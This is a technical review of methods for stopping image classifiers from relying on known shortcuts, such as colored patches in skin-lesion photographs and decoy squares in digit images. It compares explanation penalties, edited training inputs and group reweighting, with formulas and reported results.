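# Removing known shortcuts from image classifiers by explanation penalties, edited inputs or group reweighting

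## Shortcuts that are known before training, and the information used against them

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train it on labeled pictures, adjusting the network until its outputs match the labels. Any feature that correlates with the labels can help the network match them, even if the feature is unrelated to the category. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A core feature determines the label and stays predictive after deployment.

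Developers discover many shortcuts only when a model fails, but they know of some before training starts. To make a model ignore a known shortcut, they can penalize the model for relying on that feature, edit the images so that the feature carries no information, or change how much each image counts in training. Separate research communities developed these methods. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community, which makes it harder to see how the methods relate.

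### Colored patches beside skin lesions

A standard example comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. An elliptical colored patch appears in 8,973 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues identify the patches as color calibration charts, while *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which used images from the archive to test a penalty on explanations, describes them as band-aids. Either way, the patch has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, and a clinic could easily photograph a cancer with one beside it.

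Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training images without correcting for shortcuts. The loss measures only how far the network's output is from the label. No malignant image has a patch, so the rule "a patch means benign" is right on all 8,973 patched images, about 41 percent of the collection. Learning this rule lowers the loss, and no training image penalizes it.

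That explains why the rule is available, but not why networks so often use it instead of the lesion itself. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects several explanations. Labels give the correct class but not the features that justify it. Training tends to settle on the shortcut when it is simpler or less noisy than the core feature. A very large network can also memorize the few images that lack the shortcut instead of learning core features from them. The patches fit this account well, since a colorful ellipse is easy to detect, while the diagnoses behind the labels required a tissue examination or expert consensus.

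Nauta and colleagues measured this reliance in VGG16, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs, after retraining only its final layers on lesion images. They cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into 361 malignant test images. The share that the network correctly flagged as malignant fell from 88.6 percent to 19.1 percent. Painting artificial skin over the same spots caused no comparable drop, so the fall was due to the patches and not to the loss of the skin beneath them. When they instead replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin, the share correctly recognized as benign fell only from 99.9 percent to 78.8 percent. The network had evidently also learned something about the lesions themselves, but a patch usually overrode it.

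*Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021) used a statistical test of whether a classifier's output depends on a given feature, and also found that skin-lesion classifiers use the patches, along with the patient's age and skin color. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added an artificial artifact to a chosen share of one class's images. The resulting networks relied on the artifact more or less depending on that share. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) repeats the patch task with a newer network, EfficientNet-B4.

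### Groups, masks and attributions

An ordinary test score can hide this, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same patches. In the study by Nauta and colleagues, the network correctly classified 75.0 percent of all benign test images but only 53.7 percent of those without a patch.

Researchers therefore score a classifier by group. A group is all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so two labels and two values (patch or no patch) give four possible groups. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network on the lesion images in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 96.5 percent of the benign images with a patch, 55.9 percent of the benign images without one, and 79.6 percent of the malignant images. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest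 group accuracy, here 55.9 percent. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, here 77.3 percent.

The gap of 40 points between benign images with and without a patch is not all due to the patch. Heo and colleagues note that the patched images are consistently at a lower scale and may be easier to classify for that reason, and Nauta and colleagues also suspect that patches tend to accompany clear-cut cases. More seriously, neither score covers a cancer beside a patch, because the collection has no such image. A mistake does the most harm in that case, and Nauta and colleagues could test it only by making the images themselves.

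A group label records whether a patch is present, while a mask marks which pixels in each image the model should ignore. For a lesion image with a patch, the mask is 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else; for an image without one, it is 0 throughout. An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which is large where a slight change to the pixel would change the output substantially. If a network relies on the patch and the attribution method works well, high scores should fall where the mask is 1.

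In the extreme case, perfect confounding, the shortcut agrees with the label in every training example. The lesion images are not perfectly confounded, because although every patched image is benign, 10,325 benign images have no patch. A network that predicted "malignant" whenever the patch was missing would therefore make thousands of errors in training.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that the task, rather than the strength of a correlation, should decide whether the correlation is spurious. Even a feature that correlates perfectly with the label may therefore be illegitimate. Someone sorting photographs of birds by the animals' own characteristics should disregard the water or land behind them, but the background is the relevant part for someone sorting the same photographs by habitat. No algorithm can determine from the images and labels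 alone which correlations are spurious, so all the remedies for known shortcuts need extra information from people.

### Digits with a decoy

Nobody knows every shortcut in a real image collection, and the images that would expose a known one may not exist. Researchers therefore also experiment with shortcuts they plant themselves, most often in MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

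Ross and colleagues built the original version, Decoy MNIST. They placed a gray square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training set, the square's gray value is 255 − 25*y* for digit *y*, so every 0 has a white square and every 9 a nearly black one. In the test set, the shade is random. The training data is perfectly confounded, since only ten of the hundred possible pairs of digit and shade occur. A plain network with two hidden layers reached 96 percent test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, its training accuracy rose to 99.6 percent and its test accuracy fell to 55 percent.

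Later benchmarks construct their decoys differently, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran a convolutional network on the same kind of decoy digits and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 98.8 to 78.9 percent. They also added squares to Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images, where accuracy fell from 89.1 to 58.3 percent. Heo and colleagues used a much larger decoy, a colored area that reveals the label and fills half of the image. The decoy and the digit swap places at random, and at test time the decoy always corresponds to some other digit. Ordinary training then gives 15.1 percent accuracy, barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Because this decoy always indicates a wrong digit at test time, any remaining reliance on it lowers accuracy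 more than reliance on a random decoy, which is only uninformative.

Decoy images have exact masks because the experimenter knows where each mark was placed. They are a limited test because a sharp-edged square in a known place is about the easiest shortcut a developer could face.

### What developers must supply

The remedies differ in the information they require. An explanation penalty requires masks because it adds a term to the training loss that penalizes attribution to the masked pixels. Editing the images also requires masks, along with content to fill the masked regions, such as random noise or parts of other images. This content must be independent of the label, or it becomes a new shortcut. Group-robust training, which balances the groups or favors the one with the highest loss, requires no masks, but it does require a shortcut label for each image and some images that break the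 correlation between shortcut and class.

| Remedy | Information about the shortcut | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation penalty on pixels | A mask for each affected image | A model and an attribution method that allow gradient-based training |
| Explanation penalty on a concept | A shortcut label for a representative set of images | At least one class that contains images both with and without the shortcut |
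| Noise or replacement in the masked region | A mask for each affected image | Noise, or fill-in content, that is independent of the label |
| Added copies with the shortcut changed (counterfactual augmentation) | A way to change the shortcut and leave the core features alone | Assurance that the original label still holds |
| Group-robust training | A shortcut label for each image | Examples in every group |

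Delzer and Bender state that two widely used methods require examples in every group: Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, and deep feature reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on a balanced set. The lesion images do not meet this requirement because none of the malignant ones has a patch. Suppose a developer gives total weight *a* to the patched benign images, *b* to the unpatched benign images and *d* to the malignant images. The weighted share of benign lesions is then *a*/*a* = 1 among patched images and *b*/(*b* + *d*), which is less than 1, among unpatched images. The patch therefore predicts the label under any positive weights. The only way to avoid this by reweighting is to set *a* to zero, which amounts to training the network only on unpatched images.

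Masks avoid that difficulty but take more work to produce. A shortcut label is a single yes or no, while a mask for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Nauta and colleagues used, needs a yes or no for each of about 50,000 pixels. Automation helps when the shortcut looks distinctive. Rieger and colleagues split each lesion image into segments with a standard algorithm and kept the segments whose average color differed strongly from light skin. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks, found that some missed part of the patch, and enlarged them all slightly. Other artifacts require annotation on a larger scale. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the 2019 ISIC images with masks for hair, dark image borders, surgical ink and rulers.

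A mask contains more information than a group label, so comparisons between methods that use masks and methods that use group labels are uneven. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their own comparison unfair to Group DRO. For the lesion images, the group labels can be derived from the masks, since any marked pixels mean that a patch is present.

Developers also need validation data that includes counterexamples to the shortcut, which published comparisons often take for granted. Most of these remedies have a setting to tune, such as the strength of the penalty or the amount of noise, and a validation set with the same shortcut as the training set is a poor guide to the right value. Even a remedy that can train without counterexamples may therefore need some for tuning. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of setting was unreliable when the validation data had few minority-group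 examples.

### Whether the remedies do the same job

Penalties and edits can use the same information. Friedrich and colleagues describe methods in which a person marks the irrelevant region of an image. The marked region can then be used to add a penalty to the loss or to make altered copies of the image for the training set. Ross and colleagues preferred the penalty partly because a penalty on derivatives avoids the domain-specific rules needed to simulate changes to the irrelevant pixels. They also wanted to allow for imprecise masks, so they discouraged the use of the marked pixels without deleting them. Edits, however, work with any type of model and do not rely on an attribution method, so they cannot inherit its mistakes.

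If the developers already know the shortcut, then, do these remedies do the same job, and when does the explanation penalty add anything?

The size of the change that a remedy controls matters a lot. A derivative measures the response to a slight change in a pixel of a training image, but in a clinic a whole patch is either present or absent. A network could therefore be insensitive to slight changes in every training image and still respond when a patch is added. Noise and replacement expose the network to larger changes, but only those the developer thought to include. Their value also depends on whether there is a realistic fill that leaves the lesion intact.

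The answer also depends on the data and the shortcut. Plentiful counterexamples favor reweighting, which needs no masks. If a group has no images, the developer either can't use reweighting or has to discard images. A mask may miss part of the shortcut, and some shortcuts have no location to mask, such as an overall color cast or a texture that runs through the core feature. A penalty on derivatives also adds computation because it requires differentiating the network twice. Developers commonly use attribution maps to check whether a correction has worked, so it matters whether a map is still informative after training has penalized it.

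## The case for penalizing explanations

Ross and colleagues reason that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, then training the model until its explanations agree with expert knowledge should make its behavior agree too. This requires an explanation for every image at every step of training, so they chose one that is fast to compute, the pixel derivative, also called the input gradient. LIME, a well-known alternative, explains a single prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the outputs. On the decoy digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 0.000045 seconds for the gradient.

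### The "right for the right reasons" loss

A penalty could push gradients up on the core feature or down on the shortcut. Ross and colleagues chose to push them down on the shortcut. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a core feature should be, and for an image far from the boundary between two classes it may properly be small. Written for a single image, their loss is

−Σₖ *y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (*m*ⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

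where *k* runs over the classes, *j* over the pixels and *i* over the network's weights.

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Since *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this term equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The middle term is the input-gradient penalty. The mask *m*ⱼ is 1 on the pixels to ignore, so the penalty includes only their derivatives, and squaring penalizes large derivatives disproportionately. The last term, weight decay, keeps the weights small and makes the network's function smoother.

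An image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so developers don't have to mark every image. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every pixel. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) relates this case to "double backpropagation", which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1992 to improve generalization.

Using logarithms matters when the network is confident. With two classes, let *p* be the probability of one class and *z* the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The derivative of *p* with respect to a pixel is *p*(1 − *p*) times the derivative of *z*, while that of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2*p*) times the derivative of *z*. At *p* = 0.99, these factors are about 0.01 and −0.98. A strong shortcut tends to make a network confident, so a penalty on plain probabilities would almost vanish on the images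 where the network relies on the shortcut most. A penalty on the summed log-probabilities vanishes at *p* = 0.5, where the network is undecided. Ross and colleagues report only that log-probabilities worked best in practice.

### What it costs and how to set its weight

Ordinary training runs each image forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward through the layers to find how the loss changes with each weight. The penalty takes more computation because it already contains a derivative. One backward pass finds the derivative with respect to the pixels, and a second goes back through that calculation to find how the penalty changes with each weight. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) report that computing the weight gradients in their experiments was 2.5 times slower when the loss contained input gradients. They suspect that the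 extra computation has held these methods back. Their alternative switches between fitting the labels and moving toward a model that satisfies the constraint, so training can take fewer of the slow steps.

A validation set with the same shortcut is little help in choosing λ₁, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are of similar size. In most of their experiments, this meant λ₁ = 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the penalty outweighed the labels and the network did no better than chance. The rule can be applied without counterexamples to the shortcut, although they checked it against test accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer held.

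### The experiments of 2017

The simplest test used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colors. In one class, the four corners matched and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither condition held, so either rule was enough to separate the classes. A network trained without the penalty consistently learned the corner rule. Penalizing the gradients at the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This required masks marking the corners in about 1,000 examples, 5 percent of the dataset, or in only 50 if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

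Masks also reduced the amount of data needed. When Ross and colleagues penalized every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty.

In a second experiment, on tabular data, Ross and colleagues joined four flower measurements to 30 breast tumor measurements so that the flower's species always matched the diagnosis. Average test accuracy was 92 percent, but fell to 81 percent when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. Networks trained with a penalty on those four measurements scored almost the same whether or not the test set included them.

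On the decoy digits, penalizing the gradient on the gray squares raised test accuracy from 55 percent to the network's level on ordinary MNIST. Ross and colleagues also tried a version without human masks. They trained one network, found the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained another with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. A single round restored the baseline accuracy, though by the last round some networks had begun to use the squares again.

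These networks were small, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and the masks were exact. The results established that the penalty can change which rule a network learns, but not that it works on photographs.

### Why the penalty can work without counterexamples

The penalty helped even though the decoy matches the label in every training digit. A linear model shows why. Suppose a core feature *c* and a shortcut *s* both equal the label, +1 or −1, in every training example, and the model's score is *uc* + *vs*. The score is then (*u* + *v*) times the label, so the labels constrain only the sum of the two weights. Weight decay alone would split that sum equally. The derivative of the score with respect to *s* is *v*, so a strong penalty on that derivative drives *v* toward zero, and training raises *u* to compensate.

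Pukdee and colleagues give a more general account, in which a constraint on explanations rules out some of the models that fit the labels, so choosing among the rest takes fewer labeled examples. Their bound also accounts for the harm a bad explanation can do, since a strict constraint may exclude every good classifier.

For the lesion images, the penalty's main advantage over group-robust training is that it doesn't need examples of cancer beside a patch, which the dataset lacks. The developer also doesn't have to invent what the skin under the patch looks like, so the network trains on unaltered photographs like those it will process in a clinic.

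The masks can also differ from image to image. A single list of forbidden pixels would not work for the decoy digits, because their squares move between corners. The masks are needed only during training, so nobody has to find the patch in a new patient's photograph. Adding noise to the patch or replacing it only during training has the same advantage, but cropping it out of every image does not.

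Finally, the loss directly penalizes the output's dependence on the shortcut pixels. With edited images, the developer shows the network examples and relies on it to generalize from them. However, the penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed discourages this dependence only locally, for small changes to the training images.

### A derivative describes one point

In the linear model, *v* is the same everywhere, but a neural network's derivative can change a short distance from a training image. Ross and colleagues knew this and called gradients "first-order explanations". They argued that a gradient is still faithful to the model, since it comes from the model's own function, and is easy to include in a loss. This is a good defense of the gradient's accuracy at a training image, but the gradient still doesn't describe the model farther away. Heo and colleagues later proved that small gradients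 at the training points are not enough without strong weight decay.

Ross also found in 2018 that an oversized penalty pushes training toward flat areas of the function, usually near the edges of the training data, instead of toward a better rule. He suggested penalizing second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. On a toy problem with two inputs, this gave wider and flatter decision boundaries and avoided the problem. Calculating second derivatives exactly multiplies the computation by the number of inputs, which is more than 150,000 for a typical photograph, but comparing gradients at slightly different points gives a usable estimate.

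Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) give the most developed reply in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They consider every image that differs from the training image by at most ε in the masked pixels, and penalize the largest masked gradient among them. If that gradient is below δ, no such change to the masked pixels can move the output by more than δ × ε. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so they tried three approximations. Random sampling and a step-by-step adversarial search can both miss the maximum. Interval bounds, which track the range of possible values through each layer, overestimate it, so a small bound guarantees that the true maximum is also small.

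| Training | Decoy digits: average group / worst group (%) | Lesion images: average group / worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 / 22.4 | 82.0 / 51.7 |
| Penalty at the training image only | 92.2 / 85.4 | 72.5 / 63.0 |
| Penalty over the ball, random sampling | 93.3 / 88.9 | 87.3 / 78.2 |
| Penalty over the ball, adversarial search | 93.5 / 89.5 | 85.7 / 66.7 |
| Penalty over the ball, interval bounds | 97.0 / 94.7 | 85.4 / 71.5 |

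On the lesion images, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that it had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. All three wider penalties avoided this drop in average accuracy. Their ranking on the lesion images is less certain, because the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs was as high as nine points. The wider penalties also needed fewer masks, and Ghitu and colleagues report good results with masks on only 20 percent of the training examples.

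Even the interval version covers only changes up to ε, and replacing skin with a bright patch is a large change. An unpatched image also has a mask of zeros, so neither the original loss nor the interval version directly limits how the network's prediction changes when a patch appears beside a cancer. The developer has to hope that what the network learns from the patched benign images carries over to images of cancers.

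### Other attributions and recent work

Another response is to keep the penalty but replace the gradient with a less local attribution. Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, which splits the output into the part due to a chosen region and the part due to everything else. Ghitu and colleagues tested a smoothed gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the image. They also cite earlier penalties on LIME explanations and on influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples affect a prediction. Two recent medical methods, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) and *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), use Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's internal feature maps. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses relevance maps made for vision transformers, a newer type of network,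 and describes them as more stable than raw gradients. Other penalties apply to the network's internal representation of a concept, so they need no pixel mask.

Much of this recent work marks the relevant region and discourages attribution outside it. The medical methods use boxes drawn by experts, which often include healthy tissue. *Learning from the Right Regions* does not require the attribution to fill the box, because that requirement would teach the network to use the healthy tissue too. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* gets its masks from vision-language models, which removes much of the labor of marking regions by hand.

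The reported gains depend on the task. *Learning To Focus* (2026), which guides networks toward the relevant anatomy, reports better classification of medical images and more robustness to disturbances such as noise. Networks prone to using the background benefited most. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to supervise the difference between the attribution maps for two classes. This raised the area under the ROC curve for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but brought no gain on the original task.

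*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested more directly whether correcting a model's explanations also corrects its behavior, using clothing images with planted shortcuts. Penalties on attributions moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut was random. The explanations improved much more than the behavior, which casts doubt on the hope that fixing one will fix the other.

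Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, still use masks but drop the attributions. They argue that many attribution methods describe a network poorly, and that the penalty and the label loss can pull the weights in opposite directions. Their masks mark a small region that is sufficient for the label, such as a bird's beak. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the whole network on the labels. The second feeds the network only the marked region and adjusts one added layer until the full image's features resemble the region's.

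With 60 photographs of two similar bird species, average accuracy was 68.4 percent for training on labels alone, 74.9 percent with an input-gradient penalty and 86.0 percent with the two-step method. With 100 drawings of triangles pointing up or down, the averages were 68.7, 64.3 and 87.4 percent, in the same order. When colored squares indicated the class of every training bird, accuracy on clean photographs was 69.8, 73.3 and 87.8 percent.

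Tao and Shokri conclude that the gradient penalty rarely beats training on labels alone. Their bird results are somewhat more favorable to the penalty, but accuracy with either method varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. The two-step method's success is also weak evidence for penalizing attributions, because the method uses no attributions and its second step depends on an edited image. The most promising results are for small datasets. In telling drawn foxes from cats, 50 images with masks gave about the same accuracy as 500 with labels alone. When developers already know about a shortcut, Tao and Shokri recommend removing it and training on the cleaned data, which they consider simpler and more effective than a penalty.

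## The case for editing the inputs

Tao and Shokri advise cleaning the data first, which treats a known shortcut as a fault in the training images. The developer then changes the images without changing the loss function.

Suppose an image consists of a core feature *c* and a shortcut *s*, and the developer replaces *s* with a value *s*′ chosen without regard to the image or its label. Then P(*y* | *c*, *s*′) = P(*y* | *c*), so the classifier with the lowest expected loss on the edited images ignores *s*′. The argument is weaker if the original images stay in the training set, because *s* still predicts the label there. The best classifier gains nothing from *s* if *c* alone determines the label. But when *c* leaves the label uncertain, as with a borderline lesion, a network could still lower its loss by using a shortcut such as a patch in the image.

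### Kinds of edit

Constant fill sets every masked pixel to one value, such as the average color of the training set. This removes everything inside the mask, but a flat gray ellipse that appeared only beside benign lesions would be a new shortcut. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine the average with a blurred version of the region and a version that keeps only its gradual changes. They choose the regions by attribution because they want to stop networks from depending on a single cue, whether or not it is a known shortcut.

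Pixel shuffling scrambles the pixels inside the mask. This destroys shapes and textures but keeps the colors, so it would leave the uniform gray squares in the decoy digits unchanged.

Region noise adds a fresh random number to each masked pixel every time the image is used in training. Larger regions need stronger noise, because averaging over more pixels cancels more of it. The original decoy squares have 16 pixels, and the shades for neighboring digits are 25 gray levels apart. Averaging over 16 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four, so even noise with a standard deviation of 100 typically shifts the average shade by only about 25.

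Region replacement removes the masked part of an image and fills it with content chosen independently of the label. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automate this for backgrounds in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They tested the method on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto scenes of water or land, in which most waterbirds appear over water. A small network first separates the bird from the background, and 287 hand-marked images were enough to train it. A second network then fills the hole that the bird leaves. While the classifier trains, the program resizes, shifts and rotates each bird and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

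If the lesion images are edited only inside the mask, the training set still has no images of cancer beside a patch. To create them, the developer has to paste patches into malignant photographs, as Nauta and colleagues did for their tests. Like erasing patches, pasting them removes the incentive to learn the patch rule, but it also trains the network on these images, which matter most.

An edited image and its original form a counterfactual pair, two images that differ only in the shortcut. People can make these pairs by hand or with an image generator. A small number may be enough. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) used 124 pairs on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the class.

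### Counterexamples from a user's corrections

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned a user's objections to a classifier's explanations into edited training images. Their system shows the user a prediction and a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. The system then makes several copies of the image, changes only the marked part in each, keeps the label and retrains the classifier with the copies added to the training set.

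The new content can be random, a chosen alternative, or the same part of another training image from the same class. The last option is risky for a known shortcut. If the confounding is perfect, all images of a class have the same shortcut value, so copying the square from one decoy 3 to another changes nothing. Content copied from other images therefore has to be drawn from the whole dataset.

The linear model with score *uc* + *vs* shows how the copies work. Suppose training finds the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. If *c* and *s* always equal the label, the only condition is *u* + *v* ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is *u* = *v* = ½. A copy with the opposite value of *s* adds the condition *u* − *v* ≥ 1, which changes the smallest solution to *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so the classifier does not use the shortcut. Teso and Kersting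 give the general version of this argument for classifiers that maximize the margin between classes.

On Fashion-MNIST with decoy squares, adding one randomized copy per image raised accuracy from 48 to 82 percent. A second test trained a support vector machine, a linear model that maximizes the margin, on the 5 by 5 pixel images where either of two rules separates the classes. The copies had little effect with the usual penalty on squared weights, but with a penalty that favors rules with few nonzero weights, corrections supporting the corner rule moved the classifier clearly toward it. The edits therefore work better when the type of model suits the intended rule.

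In the same experiments, Teso and Kersting used edits with neural networks, support vector machines and, for text, logistic regression, without needing a new loss for each. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a penalty on Grad-CAM maps, by contrast, works only with convolutional networks. A developer who later switches to another architecture can keep the edited images. The edits also require no second derivatives, and they don't depend on an attribution method if a person supplies the mask. Anyone can check an edited photograph more easily than a gradient. The main drawback is a larger training set, and Friedrich and colleagues found that counterexamples needed more marked images than the penalties they tested.

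### Average, worst-case and guaranteed noise

Heo and colleagues treat the mask as a description of the changes that a network should withstand. For an image *x* with label *y* and mask *m*, their ideal loss is

ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α · max ℓ(*f*(*x* + *ε* ⊙ *m*), *y*)

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the maximum covers every perturbation *ε* that changes no pixel by more than κ. The weight α sets the importance of the second term. As with the wider penalty of Ghitu and colleagues, the exact maximum is impractical to find, so they compare three substitutes.

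Avg-Ex replaces the maximum with an average over *K* random draws, which makes it a form of region noise:

ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + (α/*K*) Σₖ ℓ(*f*(*x* + *ε*ₖ ⊙ *m*), *y*), with each *ε*ₖ drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²

Each draw requires another forward and backward pass, so the computation grows by a factor of about *K* + 1. Even when the average is low, a few perturbations can still change the prediction.

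PGD-Ex searches for those perturbations with projected gradient descent, a standard way to attack neural networks. The search computes how the loss changes with each masked pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change larger than κ. Heo and colleagues repeat this seven times and train on the result, *ε*\*:

ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α · ℓ(*f*(*x* + *ε*\* ⊙ *m*), *y*)

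The search uses first derivatives with respect to the pixels, but training then treats *ε*\* as fixed, so it needs no second derivatives. Even so, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training on the lesion images, while the input-gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long.

IBP-Ex avoids the search by calculating a bound. It starts from the interval between *x* − κ*m* and *x* + κ*m* and works out, layer by layer, the range that each unit's value could take. A linear layer with weights *W* and offset *b* turns a midpoint *q* and half-width *r* into a midpoint *Wq* + *b* and a half-width |*W*|*r*. At the output, this gives a lower limit *l*ₖ and an upper limit *u*ₖ for the score of each class *k*. The loss then uses the least favorable combination:

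ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α · ℓ(*f̃*, *y*), where *f̃*ₖ = *l*ₖ for the correct class and *u*ₖ for every other class

If the correct class still has the highest score in *f̃*, no permitted change to the masked pixels can alter the prediction. But the bound is pessimistic, because two units' responses to a pixel can cancel out at the output while the calculation still widens the range for both. This excess accumulates with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers. Training with IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training. They describe it as ten times faster than PGD-Ex, but the times they list imply it is little more than twice as fast.

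Training on edited inputs therefore isn't necessarily faster than training with a penalty, even though it avoids second derivatives. The time savings are clearest when a developer edits the inputs once, before training, and reuses them for every model.

### Requiring the same output for both images

All these losses compare the prediction for an edited image with its label. A consistency loss compares the edited image with the original instead. For an edited copy *x*′, a simple version is

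ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖²

where *h* is either the network's output or the activations of one of its internal layers. In the linear model, changing *s* from 1 to −1 changes the score by 2*v*, so the second term is 4λ*v*². Training then pushes *v* toward zero even if both images already have the correct label. The term needs no labels of its own, but a network that gave every image the same output would satisfy it perfectly, so something else has to keep the classes apart.

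Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that merely adding edited images leaves a network free to keep information about the background in its internal layers. They make four versions of each training image, with the same object against different backgrounds, and train the network to represent the versions alike. For a version with representation *z*, another version of the same object *z*⁺, and all the other images in the batch *z*ₙ, the loss is

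−log [exp(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(*z*, *z*ₙ)/τ)]

The sum in the denominator includes *z*⁺, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations. The parameter τ, set to 0.2, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest images. The numerator pulls the representations of versions of the same object together, while the denominator pushes those of different images apart, which prevents the network from representing everything identically.

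After this stage, Yadav and colleagues trained the classifier with Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5 percent, and it fell to 89.6 percent when they skipped the first stage and trained on the generated images directly. They take this as proof that adding images is not enough. But the shorter version also had ten fewer rounds of training, so the consistency loss may not explain the whole difference.

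### What complete invariance guarantees

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe what a complete set of edits would achieve. Their experiments use text, but the definitions also apply to images. Let *Z* be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the presence of a patch. Let *X*(*z*) be the image that the camera would have recorded if *Z* had been *z* and all else had stayed the same. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

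*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

except perhaps in cases of probability zero. Veitch and colleagues prove that if *Z* has discrete values, such as yes and no, the image has a well-defined part that *Z* does not affect. A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends on that part alone.

The main theoretical argument for editing is that a network that gives the same output for every valid edit of every image ignores the patch completely, however large the change. But for the network to rely only on the core feature, the part of the image that the edits leave unchanged must contain that feature and be free of other shortcuts, such as a ruler or a dark border. If a patch covers the edge of a lesion, for example, invariance may require the network to ignore the edge, even though it would help with the diagnosis.

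Veitch and colleagues also show when the invariant classifier with the lowest loss in training has the lowest loss of all invariant classifiers on new data. This holds if the label causes the features and only the non-causal association between label and shortcut changes, while the causal relations and the frequency of each label stay the same. For skin lesions, the label plausibly causes the features, since the disease produces the appearance. Constant label frequencies are less realistic, because roughly a tenth of the lesion images are malignant and a clinic may see a different share.

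If the features cause the label, the result needs more assumptions. The association must be purely spurious, meaning that once *Z* and the unaffected part of the image are known, the rest of the image gives no further information about the label. The association must also come entirely from how the examples were selected or entirely from a hidden common cause, and in the second case the effects on the label must be additive.

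A stronger theorem, that the invariant classifier does best in the worst possible environment, also requires each shortcut value to occur with at least two labels. The lesion images don't meet this requirement because patches appear only in images of benign lesions.

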